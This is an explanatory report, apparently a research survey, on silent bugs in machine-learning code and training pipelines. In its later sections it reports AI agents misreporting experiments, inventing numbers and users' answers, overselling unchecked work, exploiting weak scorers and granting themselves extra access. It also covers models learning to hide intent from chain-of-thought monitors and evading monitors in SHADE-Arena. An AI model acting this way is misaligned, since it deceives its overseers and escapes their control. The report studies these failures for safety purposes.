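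The percentages differ mainly because the studies used different samples. Many forum posts are questions about something other than a bug, and the Keras study included only silent bugs that somebody had reproduced and fixed. Of these figures, 38% is the best estimate of the share of known bugs that are silent, because it comes from a sample of repaired bugs of every kind. In that sample, 38% of the bugs let the library run but gave wrong results, and 54% caused a crash. The true share of silent bugs is probably higher, because crashes are much easier to notice.

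In Keras, 30% of the silent bugs were wrong calculations, 21% were settings that did not take effect properly and 19% were misleading messages on the screen. One of the wrong calculations resembled the gradient accumulation bug. Keras averaged the mean losses of batches without weighting them by batch size, so a mean loss of 10 for a batch of two examples and 9 for a batch of one gave 9.5 instead of 9.67. This affected only the displayed loss, not the training.

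A more serious bug damaged models when users saved them. In Tambon and colleagues' example, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Of the 103 developers who answered their survey, 73% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs with visible symptoms. The researchers had emailed more than 4,000 people, so those who replied may have had an unusual interest in the subject.

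The silent bugs from the PyTorch forum were mostly in users' own programs. Hong and colleagues traced 54% to training and execution (for example, a missing command or an unsuitable loss function), 25% to the model, 16% to the data and 5% to the use of GPUs. Their sample includes more than what is usually called a bug, since 40 of the 365 cases involved poor settings, such as too high a learning rate. Forum posts also overrepresent beginners, although the researchers found that developers with more than a year's experience still asked about simple silent bugs.

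Compiler bugs are harder for users to avoid. Silent errors in the PyTorch compiler made up 19.2% of high-priority reports, almost as many as compiler crashes (19.6%). One such silent error stopped the language model OLMo from learning properly. PyTorch's developers chose which reports to mark as high-priority, so these percentages reflect their concerns rather than how often the compiler goes wrong.

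Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also looked at why tests had not caught the bugs in Transformers. Of 230 bugs, only 14 had made a test fail at the time somebody introduced them. That does not mean the tests catch 6% of all mistakes, because programmers would have fixed many others before adding their code to the library. For 139 of the bugs, the researchers ran the tests to see what had gone wrong:

- No test ran the faulty function at all (32%).
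- A test ran the function, but not under the conditions that triggered the bug (42%).
- A test ran the faulty lines and still passed, because it did not check for the right thing (26%).

More of the usual tests would help with the first two groups. For the last group, someone has to work out what the correct result is. vLLM developers often handle this by comparing its output with that of Transformers, but if both make the same mistake, vLLM will still pass.

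A bug can remain hard to find even after somebody notices a symptom. In the study of distributed frameworks, almost every type of cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms. In one case, DeepSpeed users saw warnings from a feature they had turned off and suspected the warning system, but the cause was chips sending each other numbers in the wrong format. Some bugs appear only at full scale. A user who tried to reproduce one without the original eight large GPUs got stuck for an hour and never saw the error.

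The repairs were often easy, and 48% changed no more than ten lines of code. Yu and colleagues found only nine qualifying bugs in Megatron-LM, compared with 168 in DeepSpeed, but this is weak evidence that Megatron-LM is more reliable, because they counted only bugs that developers had labelled and linked to a repair. *TTrace* (2025) tested Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library with a tool for checking distributed training. It found three new silent bugs in their latest stable releases, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

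### When several bugs overlap

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse for about a month. The bugs affected how the company served its models, not how it trained them, but they were silent in the way training bugs can be, because Claude kept answering and most of its answers were fine.

The first bug began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the wrong servers received 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

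A faulty setting introduced on August 25 occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer. The third bug also began in late August and affected TPUs, but an earlier fix had been hiding it.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their code sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, so they could pick different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Removing the workaround made the answers worse because this method sometimes returned completely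 wrong results.

Even then, the compiler bug was hard to isolate. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The overlap made each bug harder to recognise. The bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. If engineers had fixed one bug on August 30, complaints about the other two would have continued, and the fix could have seemed not to work. Anthropic writes that it did not immediately connect the rise in complaints on August 29 with the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

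Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The average score would also probably have fallen very little at first. If Claude succeeded on 90% of ordinary requests but only 45% of those sent to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower its overall success rate by 0.36 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points at that success rate, so it could not reliably detect the drop. If 16% were misrouted, the success rate would fall by 7.2 points, which the same benchmark could detect, but only if its questions passed through the faulty routing. In response, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use.

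Users began complaining in early August, weeks before the company opened an investigation, and their reports helped the engineers isolate the bugs. Code that trains or tests an unreleased model has no outside users to notice bugs.

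## How reliable is the machine learning research code that AI agents write?

AI agents that carry out whole machine learning projects often report results that their own code does not support. In audits from 2026, the share of projects where this happened ranged from 5% to 77%, depending on the agent. No one appears to have published the number of defects per thousand lines of AI-written code in any laboratory's training pipeline. Laboratories keep that code private, and the available studies count faulty papers, failed tasks or false claims instead.

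### Traps for two automated research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper without human help. Language models plan the experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini for its code, so the study describes models well behind current ones.

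The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for instance, "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red") decides whether its label is "accept" or "reject". To find out whether the systems would cheat by training on the test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would get every flipped example wrong, so

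highest honest accuracy = 1 − share of labels flipped

An accuracy well above 80% or 70% would suggest that test answers had leaked into training. Neither system leaked test data, but both sometimes used partial or synthetic data instead of the full dataset. In one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% where the ceiling was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up a synthetic dataset, giving faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither run's paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in five runs, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this too.

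A smaller test set makes a lucky score more likely. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 10,000 examples and 1.4 points with 1,000. Synthetic data is worse, because the score may be unrelated to performance on the original task.

Five of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored within half a point of 50%, the score expected from guessing, while another came within 0.3 points of its ceiling. The low scores could have come from weak methods or from silent bugs, such as labels attached to the wrong examples. Both can produce the same score, so a researcher who trusted a score lowered by a bug might abandon a good idea.

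Both systems also tended to favour experiments with high test scores when choosing what to report. They did so even after Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of the five experiments they were choosing from, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

Selecting results this way inflates them. Suppose that several methods are equally good and that chance moves their test scores with a standard deviation of *σ*. The best score will exceed the true level by an average of about 1.16*σ* for five methods and 1.87*σ* for 20. If *σ* is one point, trying 20 useless variations will produce an apparent gain of almost two points. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but an automated system can try many more variations. People designed the two systems to work this way, so a better coding model would not remove the fault.

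In another test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. This did little harm because the researchers had shuffled the list, but if the list had been sorted from easiest to hardest, the system would have tested only on the easiest data. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18.0% of the time when it could not.

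### Papers that do not match their code

Newer agents still produce papers that misdescribe their experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics in May 2026. Each agent made three attempts per topic, for a total of 117 papers. Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its code, logs and results, looking for four kinds of problem:

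- **Paper-artifact mismatch:** the paper's numbers differ from the recorded results, or the paper describes components or settings that the code does not have.
- **Fake references:** a cited work does not exist, or the paper gives the wrong authors or publication details.
- **Plan/execution mismatch:** the experiments leave out something that the agent's plan or paper called for, such as a comparison with an existing method.
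- **Underpowered experiments:** the evidence is too thin for the claim, for example because the agent used one small dataset or a single random seed.

| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-artifact mismatch | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

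Each percentage comes from 39 papers, so Codex's 5% is just two papers. Still, the gap between Codex and Kimi Code is far too large to be chance. It may be partly because Codex attempted less, which left it less to misreport but may also have limited what its research could find. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper and often described its work as a pilot study, while Kimi Code planned 13.2 and finished in less time than the other two agents.

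A paper may not match its recorded results even when the code is correct, because the agent may have invented a number, as Claude Code sometimes did when its experiments failed. Faulty code can also go undetected by this comparison. If an agent used an averaging function that skips the first score and copied the result accurately into its paper, the paper would match the recorded results. The mismatch rates therefore show how far a supervisor can trust an agent's account of its work, but the rate of coding mistakes could be higher or lower.

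*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) compared agents' code with what the agents had written about it. The study started with 188 repositories (project folders holding code, results and a report) from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, and could audit 96 of them. Three Claude models suggested possible problems. Three of the researchers checked each suggestion and also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing.

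Inconsistencies between report and code were found in 28 of the 96 repositories, or 29%. In ten cases, the code used a substantially different method from the one in the report. Seven cases involved data leakage, four involved false settings and four involved missing components. In one case a component never ran, and in another a result was typed directly into the code. Six other problems, such as missing dependencies or exposed passwords, affected reproducibility or security more than the accuracy of the report. The main categories add up to only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have had only a problem of this last kind.

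One report claimed that its method reduced the error in estimates of a treatment's effect from 0.1829 to 0.1539. It attributed the improvement to a technique that uses each subject's estimated chance of receiving the treatment, but the code used a different technique. The improvement may have been real, but anyone who built on the report would have relied on an idea that the experiment never tested.

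Running the code again would not reliably expose such problems. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, and eight of those (24%) had an inconsistency. So did 20 of the other 63 (32%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. A failure to reproduce a number was also weak evidence of a mistake. In one repository, the full experiment could not run because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

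The 29% comes from about half of the original collection. The researchers excluded 92 repositories, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. The overall rate would be 15% if all the excluded repositories were sound and 64% if none were. The researchers also had no comparable audit of human projects, and they point out that human papers often differ from their code too.

The agents in these audits are no longer the strongest available. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Newer agents may misreport less, but nobody has published a repeat of either audit with current models.

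Measuring a defect density would take a different kind of audit. Two teams could search the same sample of training code without seeing each other's findings. If the first found *n*₁ defects, the second found *n*₂, and *m* of these were the same, the total would be about

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

For example, if the teams found 30 and 24 defects, with 12 in common, the estimated total would be about 60, including 18 that neither team found. In a sample of 20,000 lines, a total of 60 would be 3 defects per KLOC. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same difficult bugs, as they probably would with silent ones.

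### Failed tasks and hidden defects

The best figures from inside a laboratory come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

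Success rates also varied with the type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for users. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That is harsher than the figure supports, because some of those tasks may still have succeeded after a person stepped in.

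These failures are not escaped defects. If an agent cannot get a program to work and a researcher has to take over, the researcher knows there is a problem and can fix it or drop the task. An escaped defect is in work that everyone considers finished. If agents attempt *T* tasks, appear to succeed in a share *s* of them, and leave a hidden defect in a share *q* of those apparent successes, then

finished tasks with hidden defects = *T* × *s* × *q*

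Suppose that *q*, the share of successful tasks with undetected defects, is 10%. At a success rate of 46%, an agent given 100 tasks would produce about five pieces of work with undetected defects. At a success rate of 80% and the same *q*, it would produce eight. A higher success rate can therefore increase the number of undetected defects unless *q* falls. OpenAI's figures estimate the success rate, *s*, but no laboratory has published *q*.

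The value of *q* may be considerable even when the code passes its tests. In the Foresight-SWE experiment, most working solutions contained the later defect the researchers were looking for, but the researchers had chosen the tasks because a human developer had introduced such a defect in each.

Some failures are also easier to see than others, which could explain part of the gap between 79% and 25%. Serving code has plainly failed if it crashes or runs too slowly. But an agent that misses a subtle problem while monitoring a training run may appear to have succeeded, because the run continues and nobody learns of the problem.

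The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which could also affect the success rates shown. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, such a chart would show a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Silent bugs are also most likely to go unnoticed in tasks with unclear outcomes. The same report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, so people were still looking at much of the longer work as it happened.

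### How often agents overstate their success

Supervisors who do not read the code have to rely on what the agent tells them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research group Transluce, looked for false or overconfident claims in 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from the group's own use of coding agents and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

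The study calls such claims overselling. An agent oversells if it would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol argued the other side in cases that Opus had marked as severe. A false claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production.

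Overselling of any severity occurred in 34.7% of one set of transcripts and 5.7% of the other. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The sixfold gap is a reason not to apply either rate to a laboratory, where the users, agents and tasks would differ from those in both sets.

Many of the milder cases are fairly harmless. In one, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it as "verified working", although it could not log in to see the page. The link may well have worked. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to ask its user about 16 design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

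Overselling is different from accidental error. An agent oversells its work if it says "all tests pass" without running them, even if the code is perfect, but not if it runs the tests and accurately reports that they passed, even if they missed a silent bug. The judge's rules also excluded claims where the agent had no easy way to know the truth. The study therefore leaves out many false reports of success that agents make in good faith, which are the ones most relevant to silent bugs.

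Transluce based the study partly on a blog post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about how coding agents misbehave. The general pattern is apparent success-seeking, in which an agent gives a false impression of success despite mistakes or failures the user would want to know about. The harm depends on how easily someone can check the work. If an agent falsely claims that a program compiles, the next person to compile it will find out. If it claims that a new training method helped because of one change, checking could mean repeating several training runs. The paper-artifact mismatches in Zhang and colleagues' audit came from this harder-to-check kind of work, in which the written report is the main product.

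Studies that rely on user complaints will miss wrong results that users don't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that 90.5% of the episodes it identified took developers extra effort and reduced their trust without causing irreversible damage. But it counted an episode only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected.

### Agents that found their operator's mistakes

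Agents also find and report mistakes made by people. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents worked on problems in mathematics, quantum computing, machine learning, astronomy and chip design. Programs scored most of the agents' solutions, and Ganesan, an independent researcher, wrote most of those programs with AI help.

Agents can catch at least some silent errors, and several reported faults in this setup that they could have ignored or exploited. Two found that a program for checking their work crashed because parts of a template were unfilled. Another noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. An agent working on a quantum problem found that a step in the supplied code produced invalid gradients at a point in the best known solution. A separate reviewing agent caught a 1,000-day error in a date used to predict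 when a possible planet would pass in front of its star.

However, the agents exploited weak scoring rules on four occasions. One agent cut a model's parameter count to one by turning four of its weights into constants, which the scorer did not count. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, and it comes from one operator. It includes the mistakes that agents reported but not how many they missed.

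One mistake by an agent got past every automated check. In a run with no human step after launch, Ganesan told the system to improve on a published table of sorting networks for 25 to 40 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. An agent chose the entry for 31 inputs, where the best known network has 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent also set the scale for the score, but it entered the two ends in the wrong order. For a network with *n* comparisons,

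intended score = (186 − *n*) / 11

actual score = (*n* − 175) / 11

The record of 180 comparisons should have scored 0.545 but scored 0.455. A worse network with 186 comparisons scored a perfect 1.0, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. Because the system reports the highest-scoring solution, it would have omitted the new record. The same mistake in a reinforcement learning grader would reward a model for doing worse.

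The system had tested whether the scoring program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better networks scored higher. A second agent reviewed the task and calculated the record's score as 0.545 because it assumed the scale worked as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.455 did not match, but did not work out why. The mistake did not affect the outcome because no agent found a network that beat the record or submitted a larger one.

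Ganesan had reversed a scale in the same way when setting up the chip design task, so this mistake is not evidence that agents write worse graders than people do. But Ganesan noticed the error and cancelled that run before any agent began work, whereas the autonomous run continued through to its final report with the scale still reversed.

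## What errors have already entered the training of leading models?

In 2019 OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with a reversed score, similar to the one in Ganesan's sorting network run, and the model learned to write the text that people rated lowest. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders could read reasoning text that the companies meant to keep from them. OpenAI also traced an odd habit in several of its models to a single misjudged reward. Laboratories can disclose only the errors they find, and they choose which to publish, so the known cases cannot show how common such errors are.

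### A reversed sign

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to train a language model on human ratings. One task was to continue text in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations that the second model scored highly.

A model trained only for a high score can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2:

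training reward = *r* − *βK*

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *K* measures how much more likely the trained model is than the original GPT-2 to write the text, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI writes that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because a minus sign in front of the whole expression turns the penalty for straying into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the penalty's sign, making it a penalty again. The model was therefore trained to maximise −*r* − *βK*, which it could do best by writing fluent text that people would hate. The table shows the effect with invented numbers and *β* = 0.1.

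| Text | *r* | *K* | Intended reward | Whole expression reversed | Reward with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly sentence | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive but fluent sentence | −3 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 100 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The friendly sentence has the highest intended reward. Reversing the whole expression would favour gibberish, whereas the actual bug favoured the offensive sentence. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the opening was innocent.

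Anyone who read the output would have known something was wrong, but the researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. The raters were presumably seeing the explicit text as it came in and had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested giving raters an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line.

### Why laboratories keep graders away from the reasoning

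Recent models write out their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought that monitors can check for signs of cheating. OpenAI tested such a monitor on an agent that had to make a project's tests pass, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent had discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its environments.

Penalising a model for planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan. Suppose an agent writes "I'll hard-code the expected answers" whenever it cheats, and a grader reads this and gives it no reward. The agent can recover the reward by solving the task properly or by cheating without writing down the plan. Both earn the same reward, and on a hard task the second is easier to learn.

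OpenAI found that training directly on the chain of thought can improve performance in the short run, but some misbehaviour remains and the model may learn to hide its intent. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post on this research, quotes OpenAI's advice against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of leading models. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI had reaffirmed its policy, on the grounds that even training a model to write shorter, more readable or more consistent reasoning could stop the text from reflecting how the model reaches its answers.

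An engineer can break this policy by accident. The program that runs an episode (one attempt at a task) usually saves the reasoning, the actions and the final answer together. If the engineer passes the whole record to the grader instead of only the actions and the answer, the grader also receives the reasoning, but the code still runs and the scores still look normal.

### Anthropic's errors

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error of this kind in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the model's chain of thought. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic had trained two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the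 same fault.

An earlier error of this kind at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to graders in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Opus 4, but that may not have been a coding mistake. It seems to have happened because the company had not clearly decided whether to prevent it.

Anthropic does not know how much the 8% error changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error alone does not explain the increase well, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and Mythos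 Preview was a much stronger model in general.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview's reasoning text contained hidden meaning, by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well. If it had been storing information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have lowered its score. This is good evidence against a secret code in the model's mathematical reasoning, but the test could not detect thoughts that the model had left out of the text.

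Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives examples of such omissions. In a small number of training episodes, researchers examining the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. In one episode, the model was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Grading the chain of thought could teach a model to omit such thoughts, but Anthropic has not established that the error caused these omissions. Models may also omit thoughts they do not need to write down.

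The harm may have been small because of the kind of tasks involved. Suppose that the task is to enter a figure in a spreadsheet and that the grader is a program that opens the file and checks the cell. The grader may receive the chain of thought as part of its input, but the reward will be the same whatever the reasoning was. The pressure on the reasoning depends on a product:

share of episodes affected = share exposed × share of exposed episodes in which the reasoning changed the reward

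If every grader had been a program that checked only the result, the second factor would have been zero and the 8% would have been harmless.

Anthropic's account does not fully support that defence, because in some cases the graders included preference models, which are trained to judge which responses are better. A preference model shown "I can't find the figure, so I'll make one up" might well give a low score, even if its instructions mentioned only whether the model had completed the task. Anthropic has not published the share of affected episodes that preference models scored, so outsiders cannot estimate the second factor.

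Anthropic's safety case for the model did not depend heavily on honest reasoning. The company writes that it has little confidence that any leading model gives a full account of its reasoning, and it does not consider reading that reasoning a reliable way to detect harmful intent. The error therefore weakened evidence that Anthropic already considered limited. It would have been more serious for a laboratory that relied on chain-of-thought monitoring as its main safeguard.

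Other faults in Anthropic's environments also got into Mythos Preview's training because the company's checks missed them. Before training, Anthropic checks environments for ways to earn a reward by cheating and for rewards that do not match the instructions. Engineers fixed the numerous problems found this way. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, such as giving themselves more access after a restriction blocked them. Anthropic believes an important cause was a lack of environments that discouraged this behaviour, and that errors in the existing environments may have contributed.

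### OpenAI's errors

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders had also been reading chains of thought. It found the errors by building a system that automatically detects this kind of exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's report before publication, examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

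An online summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the other affected models as the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI corrected the faulty reward code and extended its detection system.

OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little damage. It compared scores from graders that had access to the reasoning with scores from graders that did not. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two graders without access that had slightly different instructions. Any effect of access was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording a prompt.

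OpenAI also measured whether a monitor could still tell problem cases from innocent ones by reading the models' reasoning. Its score, g-mean², multiplies the share of problem cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of problem cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got a similar score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

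Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added. It still saw a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention something worrying, such as a goal of gaining power.

Redwood's remaining concern was that OpenAI's tests could detect only large effects. Two graders with slightly different instructions might already disagree in 3% of cases, so the comparison could miss another 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood describes a scenario in which a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed episodes and the grader marks it down each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be just as informative.

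The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct answer is 1.5 in 100,000. If the run was ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it might have been, that would be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even such a small fraction of the run may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on how training damages the chain of thought. The correction makes the fraction ten times smaller, which weakens the argument but does not refute it, because OpenAI keeps the real size of its training runs secret.

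OpenAI had also run experiments on this question, deliberately putting pressure on the chain of thought and looking for changes in several of its properties. The amounts of training it tried did not change the properties it measured, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But a rarely mentioned goal might disappear from the chain of thought faster, because the model has few occasions to mention it and the grader might penalise it every time.

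Redwood also points out that a model that had stopped mentioning a bad goal might still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out. A monitor for such actions would then work about as well as before, and the main loss would be early evidence that the model had the goal.

How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. After Redwood asked for missing information, OpenAI updated its post to answer the most important questions, but it still published no evidence for several of its claims. Redwood judged that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected favourable results. It also thought that other influences on the reasoning, such as training a new model on an older model's output, could matter more than these errors.

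### What an audit would have caught

If a share *p* of episodes exposes the reasoning and an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen episodes, together with everything the grader received, the chance of finding at least one exposed episode is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A random sample of 100 would have had about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of including at least one case of Anthropic's larger error. A sample of that size would probably have missed the smaller error.

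| Error | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

One person could read 100 records in a few days at most, so finding the 8% error would have taken little work. The calculation is for an auditor who knows that the grader should not see the reasoning and notices every time it does. An auditor who noticed only half the exposed episodes would still have a 98% chance of catching an 8% error. An auditor who did not know about the policy might read all 100 records and see nothing wrong.

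Random sampling also wastes effort when a mistake affects every episode from the same environment, because reading one episode from each environment would find even a very rare error. Errors are also easier to find when they are concentrated in one period of training. If all the exposed episodes in the smaller Opus 4.6 error had fallen in the last 1% of training, they would have made up 1% of the episodes in that period, and 100 random samples from it would have had a 63% chance of including at least one.

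A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the reward changes. An engineer takes a saved episode and replaces the reasoning, for example with an admission of cheating, but keeps the actions and the final answer. The grader then scores both versions. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, the two scores should be the same. A program can repeat this on thousands of episodes without anyone reading them.

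A grader that is a language model may give different scores to the same input, so the engineer has to compare average scores. The formula for comparing training runs, *n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*², applies here too. Suppose that repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. If an admission of cheating lowers the average score by half a point, 64 scores of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. But Redwood also considered a grader whose score shifts by one point in only 1% of cases. If all the shifts were in the same direction, the average would move by 0.01 points, and the test would need 160,000 scores of each version. The test is therefore good at finding graders that respond strongly to the reasoning, but much less useful for ruling out a weak response.

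A grader can also receive the reasoning without it affecting the score in the test. An engineer could check for this by putting an unusual string of characters in the reasoning and searching for it in the grader's input. This check would have found exposed reasoning in Anthropic's spreadsheet-style tasks even where it had no effect on the reward, and noise in the grader would not have affected the result.

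### The goblins

A habit caused by an unintended reward can also spread from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Users and staff first noticed it after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, but the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

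The strongest clue was that most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this option, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward was supposed to encourage playful language, and it unintentionally favoured one kind, creature metaphors.

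A slight preference can have a large effect on how often a model uses a word. Some training set-ups, like the one from 2019, apply a penalty of strength *β* when the model strays from the original model. In such a set-up, an extra reward of Δ for answers with a certain word eventually multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^(Δ/*β*). If Δ equals *β*, the odds rise about 2.7-fold, close to the 175% increase in "goblin". This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's account does not include Δ or *β*.

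The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI concluded that the effect of the reward had spread beyond that personality. It also describes a loop in which some of a model's answers containing creature words become training examples, and training on them makes the words more common still.

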